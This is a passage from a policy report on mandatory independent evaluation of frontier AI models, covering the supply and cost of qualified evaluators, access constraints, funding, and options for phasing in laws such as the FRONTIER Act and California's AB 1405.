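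**Liability** increases the penalty for getting caught, but only matters if someone can prove the fault. Gujarat could already revoke dishonest auditors' certificates, but this did little while hardly anyone checked their readings for accuracy. Catastrophic AI harm is a particularly poor trigger for liability because it may never happen, and if it did, the damage could be far more than an evaluator could pay. The FRONTIER Act would also give licensed evaluators broad immunity from such lawsuits. A regulator could instead penalise errors found in routine back-checks. An evaluator that repeatedly passed answers a second team found clearly harmful would lose part of its fee, and eventually its licence.

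## Supply, cost and readiness of independent evaluators

The remedies from other industries all depend on having enough competent evaluators. Frontier AI has few of them, but the laws also cover few developers. A rough calculation suggests that the existing workforce could assess the largest developers twice a year, though requiring two full assessments each time might use much of its capacity. Auditing ordinary AI products as well would require a far larger profession, and many of the people who want to join it have never done an audit.

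### Who can do the work

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that "a few hundred" people were working full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, across a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. The British government's institute alone has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Several private evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards. It had eight founding members, all in the US or the UK.

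Perhaps 10 to 20 organisations can test a frontier model for some kind of catastrophic risk, including Apollo Research, a few security and jailbreak specialists and the more active government institutes. Few cover every kind. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks, and Apollo mainly on deception. A developer seeking a second opinion on biological weapons might therefore have only a handful of candidates.

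Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The remaining evaluations number about 166, or roughly two per card, and the same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards. If one of these organisations has a weak test for hacking skills, several developers' results may share the weakness.

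The UK's broader AI assurance market had at least 524 companies in 2024 and was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). But independent firms make up a fairly small part of that market, and only 84 of the 524 companies specialise in AI assurance, as *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) notes. Many of the others presumably check things like hiring software, which is poor preparation for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

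*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit. It quotes a forecast that the global market will grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year for seven years, so a regulator shouldn't plan around that forecast.

### How much work the laws would create

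The laws set thresholds without naming companies, so any estimate of demand needs some guesses. Suppose eight developers meet the Illinois thresholds, 12 would need the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, and six would need its IVO assessment.

| Rule | Developers (assumed) | Engagements or reports a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois compliance audit | 8 | 8 |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | 12 | 12 |
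| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment, twice a year | 6 | 12 |
| The same assessment by two IVOs | 6 | 24 |

The federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one, so the bill as written would create about 24 audits and reports a year. The compliance audits mostly need people who can read records and interview staff, and large accounting firms have many of them, but the 12 IVO reports need specialists.

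METR's project on AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic took about 2.5 full-time staff 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, for one question. An IVO might have to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, the four areas that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outsiders to test. If each area took as much work as METR's project, one report would take 110 person-weeks. Twelve reports would take 1,320 person-weeks, or about 29 people working all year.

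If the workforce is 300, the work would need about a tenth of it. But more than a third of those people already work for the British institute, and testing whether a model can help with weapons may take longer than analysing a company's data. If each report took three times as long, the work would need 86 people, and requiring a second IVO would raise that to 172. Private evaluators couldn't supply that many soon without giving up most of their research.

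Similarly, Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably offer broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but couldn't immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted an audit at the highest level.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists bills from the past two years that would have required, or would still require, outside audits of everyday products such as companion chatbots, health software and systems that make automated decisions about people. The few hundred specialists in frontier AI probably couldn't audit all the companies these bills cover, and most of the work wouldn't suit them.

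### What an evaluation costs

Tests of dangerous skills can be expensive to build. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, received a request for a harder hacking test in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. EquiStamp would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

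Suppose a test needs ten of these flaws at $75,000 each, $100,000 of computing, and as much staff time as METR's project took, at $6,000 per person-week. The computing cost and the staff rate are invented.

| Cost | First evaluator | Second evaluator, same flaws | Second evaluator, new flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten unpublished flaws | $750,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Staff, 27.5 person-weeks | $165,000 | $165,000 | $165,000 |
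| Computing | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,015,000 | $265,000 | $1,015,000 |

A second evaluator adds 26% to the cost if it reuses the flaws and doubles the cost if it builds its own test. The cheaper option can catch mistakes in how the first evaluator ran the model, but not mistakes in the tasks themselves, such as the wrongly named file that spoiled four attempts in the international hacking exercise.

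Even the more expensive option costs about $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a developer that barely meets Illinois's $500 million threshold. The developer can afford that, but it is a large sum for a nonprofit that refuses fees.

The cost of reference labels depends heavily on who is qualified to judge the answers. If 5% of answers are unsafe, finding 100 unsafe ones means labelling about 2,000, which takes 6,000 judgements with three people per answer. The pay rates and times used here are invented, but the gap they produce is realistic enough to matter. If ordinary raters take two minutes per judgement and earn $30 an hour, the labels cost $6,000. If the answers concern pathogens and need biologists who take 15 minutes per judgement at $150 an hour, the labels cost $225,000. An outside verifier who relabelled a fifth of the biologists' answers at the same rates would spend another $45,000,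 far less than a second full evaluation would cost.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the market may pay expert evaluators less than their work is worth to society, and calls for public institutes to recruit and pay them. It would be sensible for a regulator to buy one shared set of expert labels, since every developer's judge could be tested against it.

### What holds evaluators back

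#### Time

According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model before release and often get only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that their time had recently shrunk from weeks to days. A developer that released a major model every two months would replace each one before an 11-week assessment of it was finished.

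Evaluators spend part of that time on problems unrelated to safety. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, developers who update a model halfway through an evaluation, and overloaded services that switch to a weaker version without notice. A regulator could cheaply fix some of these problems by requiring developers to give evaluators a stable version.

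Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and adding shorter reviews after a major release or incident. A deep audit then wouldn't have to fit between two releases, and the evaluator would already know the company when a new model arrived.

#### Computing power

Larger tests use more computing power, and outside researchers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send. They may reach the limit before they have enough answers for a precise result, and adding staff wouldn't help.

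Developers can remove this bottleneck, since they own or rent the computers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). A rule could also set a minimum number of requests that developers must allow, so that evaluators get enough access.

#### Staff who change sides

Evaluators and developers compete for the same few hundred specialists. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move in either direction, but a year-long ban on all evaluation work would waste scarce skill. A narrower rule, like the one in California's AB 1405, bars people only from auditing their former employer, so an engineer who left OpenAI could assess Google the next day.

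The shortage of independent evaluators isn't new. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called for a talent pipeline and better legal protection for evaluators (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Brundage and colleagues see universities as the quickest source of evaluators, because many researchers already have the technical skills and could use the income. But academics who hope to work for a developer after graduating may have a conflict of interest too.

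#### Funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that evaluators' funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that some evaluators receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a larger profession and calls for a common fund that developers would pay into.

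How long funding lasts also matters. Using African examples, Adan and colleagues found that project grants can produce a good evaluation but don't sustain a permanent team to track models across updates. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. A regulator that paid evaluators only per audit might create the same problem in richer countries, because someone has to maintain the tests between audits.

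#### Secrecy and security

Evaluators of weapons and hacking risks see material that could help criminals, and may also see trade secrets. Each developer now does its own vetting, so an evaluator with three clients may be vetted three times. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants federal rules to set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and security, according to MLex (2026). A single recognised clearance could save time and would make it harder for a developer to reject a critic on security grounds.

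Chinese data laws and American export controls can stop even foreign auditors with clearances from examining a domestic developer. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release.

### Standards first or demand first

California's dispute over timing began with AB 1405. According to an August 2025 analysis by the California Senate Appropriations Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA called the bill premature because comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and clear oversight didn't yet exist. They warned of expensive, inconsistent audits that might damage trust in auditing. The state's Board of Accountancy also expected inconsistency, overlapping regulators and higher costs.

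The coalition's description of the bill was partly wrong, because the bill did not impose mandatory audits. The version under discussion only regulated auditors who carried out audits required by another California statute, and no such requirement existed for AI. The coalition's warning makes more sense as an argument about what might come next.

In a joint letter with two other trade groups, the chamber and TechCA called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee saw this as a reason to act. It thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, to what standards, and with what safeguards for independence. SB 813 was meant to supply much of that framework, but the chamber opposed the bill unless it was amended. The objection had some merit, because a seven-person commission could hardly have mastered AI in medicine, finance, transport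 and cybersecurity. Lawmakers later dropped the commission from the bill.

Supporters reply that a profession won't grow until somebody has to buy its services. An August essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification and draw engineers and security researchers into it, much as financial audits became an expected sign of credibility. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes a related case for licensed organisations that test models with their own methods. Fathom has a stake in the proposal because it sponsored SB 813 and helped develop the IVO idea.

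Gujarat's pollution audits suggest that demand can create auditors fairly quickly but doesn't make them accurate. The state's audit requirement sustained dozens of firms, but many of their readings were false until the regulator changed who paid them and rechecked their work. A mandate that starts before anyone checks auditors' work may reward those who charge the least.

Brundage and colleagues want demand to expand the auditing market, but warn that requiring more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. They propose regular public reports on how much auditing capacity exists and how good it is, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise asks who audits the AI auditors, although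 Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance and might well gain from such a system.

Some developers seem less worried about supply than the trade groups are. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would require covered developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Anthropic also asks the government to fund new evaluators, which suggests it doesn't expect the market to supply enough of them on its own.

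#### Doubts among people who want outside checks

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which required audits but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. More auditors wouldn't have fixed that law. The frontier laws' focus on catastrophic risk could also prove too narrow.

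Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries about what evaluators leave out of their reports. In *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by the Lost Coast Outpost, she says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios much the same. A legal duty to admit evaluators would help only if the developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator.

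The CalMatters article also says that a general-purpose technology such as a chatbot is hard to audit because it has no single use to test. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for their profession. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require evaluators inside the leading companies and define an adequate audit.

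### Ways to phase the rules in

Calibration disclosure can start soonest, because it mainly needs people to label answers. A developer can hire raters and publish its judge's error rates without a licensed profession of auditors. Outsiders must verify those figures, but relabelling a sample is much less work than a full audit.

California's approach of building a registry before imposing a mandate would show regulators how many auditors exist and what they say they can audit. The state estimated in 2025 that the AB 1405 programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000, which could drive out small nonprofits. A registry also wouldn't test auditors' skill, though a held-back set of labelled answers could test how well they judge harm.

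Virginia and Connecticut are moving more cautiously. Virginia is still studying IVOs, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026. A pilot will produce better evidence than more hearings, provided the state publishes the failures too, although the companies that volunteer are likely to be those most confident of passing.

Revenue thresholds limit early demand to what evaluators can handle, and they place the cost on companies that can pay. But revenue is a rough guide to danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize releasing products. Such a company could train a very capable model while earning almost nothing. A regulator could add a second trigger based on computing power or the results of dangerous-capability tests.

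Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for harms to people and property, with easier access to insurance as one incentive. This would suit the present workforce of evaluators, but it would leave everyday harms to the companies' goodwill for longer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. Brundage and colleagues think insurance fits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

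Subcontracting would let a large audit firm manage the engagement and hire specialists for biology or hacking. This would add staff quickly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become unclear who is responsible when several organisations share an audit. Subcontracting could also undermine a rule requiring multiple evaluators. If two audit firms both hire SecureBio for the biological tests, their reports would not provide independent evidence on biological risks. Each report should therefore name the organisation that ran each test.

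Public testing bodies make most sense where the work needs classified knowledge or where no private firm can afford the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sets out four ways to develop tests: government can do it, hire contractors, give grants to third parties or leave it to the AI companies. The think tank interface wants the EU to expand its public testing bodies while using grants and competitions to build a private market. The British institute shows that a government can build a large team, but £66 million a year is more than many countries will spend.

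The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for American agencies to act as neutral technical judges. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, pay them through industry fees and assign them to developers. Because the fees would be opt-in, the developers most in need of an audit might not take part.

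According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code requires external evaluation only to the extent that a developer can find qualified assessors. This avoids an impossible requirement when assessors are scarce, but it also gives developers a reason not to look very hard. A regulator could fix this by keeping its own list of qualified assessors and excusing a developer only when everyone on it is unavailable.

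A second evaluator is easiest to justify for the claims that decide a release, for example that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons. The 75 system cards cited an average of about seven evaluations each. If these all took equal effort, repeating one would take about a seventh of the work of repeating them all. The regulator should choose the claim, or at least set in advance the rule for choosing it, because a developer would naturally offer its strongest result for checking.
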